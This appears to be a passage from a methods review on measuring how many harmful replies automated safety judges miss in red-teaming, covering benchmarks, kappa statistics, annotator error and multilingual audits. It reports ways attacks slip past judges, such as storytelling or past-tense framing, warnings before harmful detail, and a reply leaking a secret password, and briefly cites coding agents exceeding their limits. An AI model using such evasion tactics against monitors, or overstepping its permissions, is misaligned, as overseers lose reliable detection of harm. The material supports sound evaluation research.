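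Other researchers might drop the replies that annotators find unclear. Dropping them would probably make judges look better, since many of those replies must be hard for judges too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, it would remove nearly half the sample.

*HarmBench Classifiers*, a download page from the Center for AI Safety, shows that the HarmBench classifier's prompt contains essentially the same rules that the annotators followed, which puts judges built around other definitions of harm at a disadvantage. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of replies, GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier study on 88.4%, and the original version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 66.9%. A judge that called every reply benign would agree on about 55%. All the judges did worse on contextual requests than on self-contained ones.

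The set was not a fresh test for the HarmBench classifier either. Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4's grading prompts on it, trained the classifier on GPT-4's verdicts, and tracked the classifier's accuracy on the same set over 15 rounds of training. The classifier would probably score lower on new replies of the same kind.

They also trained a second classifier from a different base model, with half as much training data. By their count, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. They concluded that the two differed enough for attackers to optimise against one while researchers scored the results with the other. But if the errors were independent, we would expect them to share only three or four. Two judges whose errors overlap this much would be a poor basis for a capture-recapture estimate.

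### Four judges on the same replies

Gao tested four judges: the HarmBench classifier and three small open chat models, each with a short grading prompt. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Harmful replies flagged | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 7 | 0.974 | 0.835 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 95 | 0.648 | 0.810 |
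| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 223 | 0.174 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 254 | 0.059 | 0.889 |

By the human labels, 45% of the replies were successful attacks. The four judges would have reported 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%.

With 7 misses among 270 harmful replies, the 95% interval for the classifier's false-negative rate is about 1% to 5%. The chat models did so much worse that chance can't explain the difference, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Their prompt was untuned, and they had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first. They were also much smaller than the models many teams now use as judges.

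Gao also cut each reply to its first 512 tokens before scoring it, so the judge could not detect any harmful content that came later. In long transcripts, this could cause many misses however good the judge is.

An overly strict cut-off may explain part of the low recall, since the two Qwen models flagged very few replies and nearly all of those were harmful. Each model also gave a probability of harm, but Gao reports recall only for the yes-or-no answer, so the results don't show whether a lower cut-off would have caught most of the misses or merely added false alarms.

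Even the classifier's result is hard to reproduce exactly. Gao's figures imply 59 errors, compared with 41 in the original paper. Gao ran a compressed copy of the classifier, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's stored predictions on 98.7% of replies, so compression can explain at most about 8 of the 18 extra errors.

### Rewriting the same replies in another style

A judge may do well on one set because it has learned what harmful replies in that set look like. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the style of replies while keeping their meaning. They randomly drew 50 harmful and 50 benign replies from a set of 300 in JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. Each reply had a majority label from three annotators. A language model then rewrote all 100 as bullet points, as news and as storytelling.

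Rewriting can remove harmful detail, in which case a judge would be right to change its verdict. To check for this, the researchers had people relabel the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 99% to 100% of replies.

The table gives the false-negative rates of four open judges.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
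| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The test has only 50 harmful replies, so each miss adds two percentage points to a judge's miss rate. WildGuard missed one of the original replies and LLaMA Guard missed two, a difference too small to show which is better. The 95% interval for WildGuard's miss rate runs from almost zero to about 11%.

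The comparison between styles is more informative, because each judge graded the same 50 harmful replies in every style. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18 under storytelling, which is very unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance. LLaMA Guard's misses stayed low, but its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%, so a team using it would have to read more harmless transcripts.

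These style changes were not meant to deceive the judge. Gao also found that harmless framing around unchanged harmful text can flip a judge's verdict, as did Eiras and colleagues.

### Changing the attack, the target model and the request

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines more of the ways red-team exercises differ. It uses 100 requests from HarmBench, direct requests and four other attack methods, and four open target models ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. Human labels were collected for 6,642 replies.

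The authors labelled 2,370 of these themselves. Workers from Labelbox, a commercial labelling service, labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 (partial compliance) and above counted as harmful. The authors reviewed 90 assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the reply was harmful.

The main test used 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and benign ones for every combination of attack and target model. On average, the four judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's replies and up to 58% for those of Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model. Accuracy also varied by attack, category of harm and individual request.

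Moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge, another of the four judges, gave a random harmful reply a higher score than a random benign one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

The selection of replies for labelling explains at least part of this poor performance. The researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over all the attack output, and people labelled only the replies it flagged. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages, which should be 22% harmful and 78% harmless.) StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the set, and the set lacked the plain refusals that make up much of an ordinary corpus. If judges make similar mistakes, the others will wrongly flag many of the same replies. The near-chance accuracy applies to these hard cases,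 and the same judges could do much better on a whole corpus.

Different definitions of harm may also account for some of the errors. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, whereas the HarmBench classifier's prompt excludes vague or very short instances.

The accuracy figures also don't give a miss rate, because accuracy on a balanced set is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A score of 45% could come from a judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies and flags every benign one, or from a judge that catches 30% of the harmful replies and passes 60% of the benign ones. The first would discard 10% of the harmful replies and the second would discard 70%.

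The set excludes harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. Labelling the replies it had passed was considered but rejected, because it would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. A small random sample would still have been worthwhile. If 300 randomly chosen passed replies had all turned out benign, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of 1% on StrongREJECT's elusion rate, using less than a twentieth as many labels as were collected.

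To make evaluations more reliable, the paper recommends keeping only the requests whose replies judges grade most accurately. Average accuracy was 57% on all requests (a figure caption gives 53%) and 70% on the 41 easiest. The paper uses the same accuracy figures to pick those requests, so part of the improvement may disappear on new replies. A red team that dropped the harder requests would also overlook the misses most likely to occur on them. Agreement among judges can't safely replace human labels either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

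### MLCommons' evaluators

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, had to validate a judge for AILuminate, a public benchmark that grades chatbots on their replies to 12,000 prompts. The judge combines the verdicts of several language models. Ghosh and colleagues explain that two contractors labelled chatbots' replies to practice prompts, using the majority verdict of three raters for each reply. MLCommons fine-tuned some of the judge's models on these labels, and uses a small number of human ratings to check and improve the judge.

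When choosing how to combine the models, MLCommons prioritized repeatable results and a low false-safe rate (its name for the false-negative rate). Most chatbots have had safety training, so violating replies are rare and the evaluator needs to catch them when they occur. This choice led to a high false-unsafe rate. A red team with time to read more flagged transcripts might make the same choice.

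Ghosh and colleagues give no figure for either rate in their account of the evaluator and the grading. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the rule for combining them confidential so that developers can't use the evaluator to filter their own chatbots' replies. This secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to measure the false-safe rate.

The benchmark uses the two rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each chatbot's score, and the bounds can span several grades. Most grades depend on the ratio between the chatbot's share of violating replies and that of a reference system. If the evaluator missed 30% of each system's violations and raised no false alarms, the ratio would still be correct, even though the violation counts would be too low. Such errors don't cancel out for the top grade, which requires at most 0.1% violating replies, or 12 in 12,000. A chatbot with 24 could qualify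 if the evaluator missed half of them. An evaluator that over-flags is more likely to make the grade too low.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a newer MLCommons test, also reports that language-model judges tended to class safe replies as unsafe. The test compares eight open-weight systems' replies to plain prompts with their replies to the same prompts under attack. The researchers left one of the twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation of the evaluator.

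Across all systems, the measured share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack, but three systems appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list evaluator effects among the possible causes, along with real robustness and failure to understand the altered prompts. A judge that misses more harm under attack could produce this pattern. For example, a system might give harmful replies to 10% of plain prompts and 14% of attack prompts. If the judge missed 10% of the harmful replies to plain prompts and 40% of those to attack prompts, with no false alarms, the measured rates would be 9% and 8.4%, and the system would appear slightly safer under attack.

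### From a test set to a new corpus

Testing judges on a shared set is a good way to expose their weaknesses. When one judge misses 7 of 270 harmful replies and another misses 254, a team has good reason to reject the second, at least with that prompt and cut-off. Rewriting the same replies in another style shows whether a judge's verdicts depend on style. But rankings may not hold on other test sets. The HarmBench classifier easily beat the original Llama Guard on its own validation set, but on the JailbreakBench replies a later version, LLaMA Guard 3, missed about a third as many harmful replies as the HarmBench classifier.

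The results also provide little evidence about the best current judges. Gao left closed frontier models to future work, while Eiras and colleagues and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only open judges. The GPT-4 result in *HarmBench* dates from early 2024. One practical obstacle, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is that submitting harmful requests for judgment often got the researchers' accounts suspended. A team that uses a frontier model as its judge can't assume that the model has the same low recall as Gao's small models, or that it avoids their errors.

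A single judge's false-negative rate depends heavily on the set it is tested on. The last column of this table applies the HarmBench classifier's rates to an exercise with 320 confirmed findings, using the shorter formula from the previous section.

| Test set | Harmful replies | Missed | False-negative rate | Misses implied by 320 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set | 270 | 7 | 2.6% | 9 |
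| JailbreakBench subset | 50 | 6 | 12% | 44 |
| Same subset, storytelling style | 50 | 18 | 36% | 180 |

None of the 320 findings shows which row applies to a new attack. The attack might produce replies like those in the first row or the third, or replies that are harder to judge than any in these sets.

The elusion rate also depends on prevalence, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in Gao's test. In a corpus of 10,000 transcripts with the running example's prevalence, the classifier would flag about 2,000, only about a quarter of them harmful. The elusion rate would fall from 2.5% to about 0.17%, or roughly 13 misses. If the classifier instead missed 36% of the harmful transcripts, there would be about 184 misses. The team would have to label a random sample of its own discard pile to tell these cases apart.

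## Experiments: what judge-human agreement statistics hide

Many validation studies don't publish the number of misses. They report how often the judge agreed with people, usually as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa. Both statistics mix misses with false alarms, so neither shows how many harmful transcripts the judge labeled harmless.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is another name for accuracy when the judge is scored against the reference labels, so in the running example it is 97.3%. Two labellers who assigned their labels at random would also agree often if both called nearly everything benign. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

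kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labellers would agree if each kept the same share of harmful labels but assigned them at random. The judge labels 4% of transcripts harmful and people label 5.12% harmful, so by chance both would label 0.2% of transcripts harmful (0.04 × 0.0512) and 91.1% benign (0.96 × 0.9488). Chance agreement is therefore 91.3%, and kappa is (0.973 − 0.913) ÷ (1 − 0.913), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *AdversaBench* calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate and higher values strong.

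The next table compares this judge with two others on the same 10,000 transcripts. One flags nothing, and the other flags more freely.

| | Running example | Flags nothing | Flags more freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged | 320 | 0 | 432 |
| Misses | 192 | 512 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Raw agreement | 97.3% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| False-negative rate | 37.5% | 100% | 15.6% |
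| Elusion rate | 2% | 5.12% | 0.86% |

Unlike raw agreement, kappa shows that the judge that flags nothing is no use for triage. But the other two judges have the same kappa, although one misses more than twice as many harmful transcripts as the other. The judge that misses more even has higher raw agreement, because it makes fewer errors overall. A team choosing a judge for triage needs the sensitivity or the false-negative rate, and also the elusion rate if it wants to know what fraction of the unflagged transcripts is harmful.

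Kappa also changes with prevalence. The table below keeps the judge's sensitivity and specificity as they are in the running example.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | False-negative rate | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 80.4% | 0.61 | 37.5% | 28% |
| 5.12% | 97.3% | 0.69 | 37.5% | 2% |
| 0.512% | 99.0% | 0.38 | 37.5% | 0.19% |

As harm becomes rarer, raw agreement rises towards 100%, while kappa rises slightly and then falls sharply. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if they both say yes for 52 eyes and no for 1, but 0.77 if they both say yes for 27 and no for 26. A low kappa on a corpus with little harm may therefore be due more to the rarity of harm than to the judge, and kappas from corpora with different rates of harm aren't comparable.

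Sometimes a reader can recover the misses from a paper that reports only agreement. If A is the raw agreement, p the share that people labelled harmful and q the share that the judge flagged, then

misses as a share of all transcripts = (1 − A + p − q) ÷ 2

In the running example, this gives (0.0272 + 0.0512 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 1.92%, or 192 in 10,000. Kappa can be used instead of A, because p and q determine chance agreement. Without p and q, misses can't be separated from false alarms.

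The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large in ordinary evaluations too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, including models released in 2026. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. If people preferred each position about equally often, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the judges with about 85% had kappas near 0.5. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

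Weighted kappa is a version for ordered labels, such as refusal, evasion and compliance. It penalises each disagreement by the distance between the two labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

In weighted kappa with linear weights, a disagreement two steps apart counts twice as much as one between neighbouring labels, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. With only two labels, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. Weighted kappa suits severity scales, but the penalty is small when a judge rates harmful replies one step too low, even if that puts them in a class that nobody reads.

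### Why the substitutes for kappa are worse for finding misses

When one label dominates, kappa can be low even if raters nearly always agree, so some researchers now prefer other statistics. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that three expert raters agreed 99.0% of the time on one item, but their average kappa was only 0.17 because 99.3% of the labels were the same. The paper uses Gwet's AC1 as its main statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for the same reason and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa).

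PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to raw agreement. AC1 defines chance agreement differently, and its estimate of chance agreement is small when one label dominates. For the judge in the running example, PABAK is 0.95 and AC1 is 0.97. For the judge that flags nothing, they are 0.90 and 0.95. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise finds that AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on one of the two labels. A judge can score well on both statistics while missing every harmful transcript, although they may fairly summarize how often two people agree.

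A kappa near zero can also indicate that the judge is missing violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgments with human labels. Kappa was 0.85 for unauthorised file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to prevalence. But when violations are rare, kappa is negative only if the judge and the human labellers flagged almost none of the same items. Suppose the labellers find 3 violations in 200 items and the judge flags 3 different items. The judge has missed every violation, yet raw agreement is 97% and kappa is −0.02. Three violations are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, but this result gives no reason to assume that it is high.

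### A judge that never used the "comply" label

Bin Safi found a judge that had respectable agreement but could not flag the worst replies. The study's eight judges sorted replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the reference judge, and its label for each reply was the majority of three calls, though Bin Safi does not treat these labels as the truth. The table compares the other seven judges with Gemini on 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B, 128 of which Gemini had labelled compliant.

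| Judge | Agreement with reference | Kappa | Replies labelled "comply" | Of the 128, labelled "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 0.75 | 161 | 121 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 0.74 | 164 | 119 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.0% | 0.71 | 67 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.4% | 0.67 | 179 | 117 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.64 | 51 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7% | 0.48 | 8 | 5 |

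Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the replies without labelling any of them compliant. Most replies were plain refusals, which the model usually recognised. It classed 96 of the 128 compliant replies as evasive and the other 32 as refusals. Reducing the labels to "comply" and "everything else" would raise agreement to 85.8% and lower kappa to zero.

Four-class kappa doesn't identify the best judges for triage either. Llama 3.3 70B has a higher kappa than Claude Opus 5, but it missed 68 of the 128 compliant replies, while Claude Opus 5 missed 11. Claude Opus 5 scores lower partly because it called another 62 replies compliant when the reference judge did not. Weighted kappa would make the problem harder to see. With gibberish replies excluded, Bin Safi's counts give Llama 3.1 8B a kappa of about 0.46 unweighted, 0.51 with linear weights and 0.57 with quadratic weights.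 Weighting raises the score because three-quarters of the model's errors on compliant replies were only one class away from the reference label.

The pattern held on the other three sets of 900 replies, where Llama 3.1 8B recognised 8 of 152, 1 of 101 and 2 of 41 compliant replies. Mistral 7B, which Bin Safi had kept back as a further test, recognised 2 of 152 and none of the 128. gpt-oss-20b found about as many compliant replies as a much larger model in the same family, so size alone doesn't explain the failures.

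Attack style seems to matter more. The rubric defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or an educational overview, and several attacks asked for harmful content in those forms. Of the 128 compliant replies, 63 came from attacks that put the request in the past tense, as if asking about history. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of those 63 compliant. Bin Safi suggests that small models limited to one-word answers match the style of the reply to the wording of the rubric. The study didn't test this explanation by changing the prompt. It also didn't test trained safety classifiers, yes-or-no rubrics or judges told to reason first, so the result may not apply to them.

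The number of replies that triage misses depends on which labels people read. If they read only the replies that Llama 3.1 8B labels "comply", they miss all 128. If they also read the ones it labels evasive, they read 180 replies and find 96 of the 128. With Gemma 2 9B, they would read 342 and find 126.

### Checking the counts for each class

Bin Safi proposes printing how many replies each judge put in each class, a check that needs no human labels. If a judge labels 180 replies evasive and none compliant, someone should read the evasive ones. If several judges have labelled the same replies, a rule can flag problems automatically. In its original form, the rule flags one judge if another gives some label to at least 10% of the replies and the first judge gives that label at most a third as often.

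Bin Safi revised the rule because a single judge that chose "comply" too readily could cause other judges to be flagged wrongly. Comparison judges must now agree with the reference judge more often than they would by always choosing the reference judge's most common label, and the threshold is a third of the second-highest "comply" count instead of the highest. Among the eight judges on the Gemma replies, the second-highest count was 164, so the threshold is about 55. The rule flags Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It doesn't flag Llama 3.3 70B, which labeled 67 replies "comply", although that judge missed more than half of the compliant replies.

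The check also fails when harm is rare. In the fourth set, no judge called more than 8.6% of the replies compliant, so the rule did not apply, even though Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 2 of the 41 compliant replies. At the running example's prevalence of about 5%, a judge would have to raise many false alarms to flag 10% of the replies. The counts can also look normal when a judge flags the wrong replies or when every judge misses the same ones. The check is an easy way to rule out a bad judge, but it can't estimate the number of misses.

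Human labels suggest that even the reference judge missed at least 39% of the compliant Qwen2.5 7B replies and 47% of the compliant Gemma replies. Compliance was 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma by the weighted human labels, but 16.5% and 14.9% by the judge's labels. A judge can't catch more compliant replies than it flags, so its sensitivity was at most 61% (16.5 ÷ 27.1) on the Qwen replies and 53% on the Gemma replies.

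These minimums are rough because the effective sample sizes are only 59 and 33. The 95% interval for human-labelled compliance on the Gemma replies runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so the minimum false-negative rate could be from about 21% to 63%. The annotators also used a different, six-class rubric based on whether the person got what they had requested, so some of the gap may come from the definition rather than the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the human figures, with 25.4% and 23.2%.

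### How annotator errors inflate a small elusion rate

People disagreed about these replies too. Two annotators labelled 40 of the Qwen replies and agreed on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.80. Two others labelled 38 of the Gemma replies and agreed on 78.9%, with a kappa of 0.70 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.87). The samples over-represented difficult replies, so agreement on ordinary transcripts should be higher. But even very high agreement may not be enough when misses are rare. In one validation set in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items and settled the other by adjudication. That 2% disagreement rate is as large as the elusion rate in the running example.

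Suppose a reader recognises 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly calls 1% of benign ones harmful. Two such readers, making their mistakes independently, would agree on 97.7% of the transcripts in the running example's discard pile. The elusion rate that one of them reports is, on average,

reported rate = true rate × 0.9 + (1 − true rate) × 0.01

The table applies this to a set of 9,600 transcripts. The last column counts a transcript as a miss only if a second, equally good reader independently confirms it.

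| True elusion rate | True misses | Misses reported by one reader | Misses confirmed by a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 192 | 267 | 156 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 139 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 96 | 1 |

At a true rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten of the reported misses are false. With 320 confirmed findings, the reported false-negative rate would be about 25% instead of the true 3%. Having a second reader check each reported miss removes nearly all the false ones and adds little work, since the first reader would call only about 14 of 500 transcripts harmful at the 2% rate. It also makes the estimate somewhat too low, because each reader overlooks some real misses.

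Errors in the reference labels also distort a judge's measured sensitivity. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity against reference labels of varying quality. If one case in ten is truly positive and the reference labels are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the classifier, the measured sensitivity is only 50%. Half of the cases labelled positive are really negative, and the classifier correctly classifies most of those as negative, which lowers its measured sensitivity.

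Correlated errors can have the opposite effect. Foody explains that a classifier can look better than it is when it and the reference labels tend to be wrong about the same cases. In red teaming, this could happen when an opening refusal misleads both the judge and the reader.

### How many people should label each transcript

Studies disagree on how many raters each item needs. In simulations based on several sets of subjective ratings, Korn and Welty found that reliable results often needed more than ten raters per item, while one to five is usual. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounts for raters' habits, which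 carry over from item to item. For one measure of model error, this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings from one rating per document than from two ratings on half as many documents.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies use ratings for different purposes. Korn and Welty find that having many raters helps capture the range of opinion on an item, but that adding items helps more when the aim is to match the majority vote. An elusion estimate normally uses the majority vote or an adjudicated label, which favours reading more transcripts. These studies also compare models rather than estimate a rare rate, where false positives can dominate the estimate.

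With the 90% and 1% readers described above, 500 readings would be enough for any one of three plans on the running example's discard pile. The typical error here is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and sampling error.

| Plan | Transcripts read | Average estimate of the 192 misses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader each | 500 | 267 | 103 |
| Majority of three readers | 167 | 189 | 103 |
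| One reader, and a second for transcripts called harmful | about 486 | 156 | 66 |

Having three people read each transcript nearly eliminates the bias but leaves too few transcripts, while having one person read each allows a large enough sample but leaves the bias in place. Sending only the apparent misses to a second reader works much better than either. These figures depend on the readers' error rates and assume that readers make mistakes independently, so a team should measure disagreement on a few dozen transcripts before choosing. It should also keep the labels from before adjudication, because the final labels don't show how often readers disagreed.

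### Judges that agree with each other

Because human labels are expensive, some studies instead measure whether judges agree with one another or with themselves. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 356 English replies written by GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 300 responded to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 to requests involving more obvious harm, such as violence. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. They also graded translations of the replies into five languages and ten rewordings of each advice reply.

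The study reports raw agreement alongside Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two labellers. When rating whether English replies about obvious harm were safe, the judges agreed 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On the advice replies, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. A majority vote would probably have passed most of these replies. Without human labels, the study can't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 was too strict or the others were missing harm.

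A judge's verdicts can also be perfectly consistent and still useless. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict to every advice reply in all six languages, so its raw agreement was 100% and alpha could not be calculated. A judge that calls everything safe would get the same result. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated each comparison and swapped the order of the two replies. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts (test-retest reliability was above 0.95), yet both strongly favored replies in one position. Qwen 3 8B chose that position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose it half the time.

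In Bin Safi's study, the more consistent judges missed more of the compliant replies. When the three smallest of the eight judges graded the replies three times, the number they called compliant changed by at most three in 900. The reference judge's three votes were split on 12.1% of the Qwen replies and 9.9% of the Gemma replies, but it labeled far more replies compliant than the small judges did.

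If a judge gives different verdicts on a reply and a faithful translation of it, at least one verdict must be wrong. A judge that does this for 20% of such pairs is wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts on them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, in one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too. However, they used machine translation without a thorough human check, so some verdicts may have changed because the translation changed the content. Even with perfect translations, comparing verdicts across languages would not detect harm that the judge overlooks in every language.

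## Audits by language

To find the harm a judge misses in each language, people who read that language have to label the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes such an exercise in ten languages, run jointly by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union.

The testing ran up to February 2025 and used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and prompt injection, in which part of a prompt is written to override earlier instructions. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model, which the institutes did not name, judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether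 it was a refusal. People then labelled the same replies.

### What the discrepancy rates count

The exercise's main measure of the judge is the discrepancy rate, the share of cases in which the judge's label differed from the human label. Six languages had a rate above 5%.

| Language | Discrepancy rate | Errors described in the language's own chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Only misses, on the 800 replies with published counts |
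| Telugu | 15.0% | A miss |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | A miss |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Misses and unrecognised refusals |
| French | 8.3% | Misses, but mostly disagreements about refusals |
| Korean | 6.7% | Direction unclear |

The most common cause was the judge accepting a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The reply explained what the hair must contain and how to store it, then suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply as factual and noted the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse and enable the test.

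That error is a miss, but a discrepancy can also be a false alarm. Averaged over the languages, people rated 14.9% of one model's replies and 26.3% of the other's unacceptable, or about 21% for the two together. In a language with that average and Mandarin's discrepancy rate of 10.6%, the judge would have missed half of the unacceptable replies if every discrepancy was a miss, a quarter if half were misses, and none if all were false alarms. The institutes published the share of replies that people found acceptable, but not the judge's share for each language, which readers would need to calculate the misses with the formula in the previous section.

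Some of the discrepancies may not concern harm. The French chapter reports that the judge and the annotators disagreed on acceptability in 3% of cases, but on two of the three prompt sets they disagreed in 8% of cases about whether the reply was a refusal. The French rate of 8.3% therefore probably includes many disputes about refusals, which don't matter for triage when both sides consider the reply harmless.

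### Which way the errors ran

The Japanese chapter is the only one with full counts. They cover each model's replies to 400 prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, by human label | 81 | 30 |
| Misses | 40 | 19 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Discrepancy rate for acceptability | 10% | 4.8% |
| False-negative rate | 49% | 63% |
| Elusion rate | 11% | 4.9% |

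The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable replies, or 53%, but all 52 of the replies it flagged were unacceptable. Model 2 had a lower discrepancy rate, mainly because it produced fewer harmful replies. The judge missed a larger share of Model 2's harmful replies than of the other model's, but this difference could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are about 44% to 80% for Model 2 and 38% to 61% for the other model.

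Across these 800 replies, the discrepancy rate for acceptability is 7.4%, well below the 18.9% reported for Japanese. The difference must come from the other prompts or from disputes about refusals, of which these replies had 159.

The Farsi chapter also points mostly to misses. Its annotator found 21 cases in which the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, and six in which both were equally unacceptable. Many of the 21 were largely safe replies with an unsafe detail. For example, a model refused to disclose defence secrets, then recommended messaging apps such as Telegram for passing them on. The judge reportedly accepted "all these responses". If that means all 21, it missed at least 21 of about 27 unacceptable replies. The chapter nevertheless calls the judge's performance on acceptability reasonably good. Its accuracy was good, because even 21 misses would be a small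 share of the 496 replies.

Other chapters give single examples. In French, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge quoted a refusal in its explanation and overlooked the leak. In Malay, the judge had to detect whether a reply mentioned "backpropagation", a method of training neural networks, and it passed a reply that discussed related concepts without using the word. The Kiswahili chapter also reports false alarms. In one, someone's online tax account had been hacked, and the judge flagged a reply that only explained how to view the account's transactions. The judge therefore made both kinds of error, but all the errors in the only full counts were misses.

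### Why the ten rates are hard to compare

The Farsi and Cantonese tests left out prompt injection, which caused the most discrepancies in every language tested with it except English. Farsi's 8.9% might therefore have been higher with the full set of prompts.

The human labels also varied in quality. The Farsi and Telugu replies each had only one labeller. Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed, and some changed their own labels on a second reading. According to the Japanese chapter, annotators could see the judge's verdict and the name of the model. Annotators inclined to agree with the judge would hide some of its misses and false alarms, which may partly explain why the Japanese counts contain no false alarms. Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered a label after reading the judge's output. That may have improved some labels, but it makes them less suitable for testing the judge.

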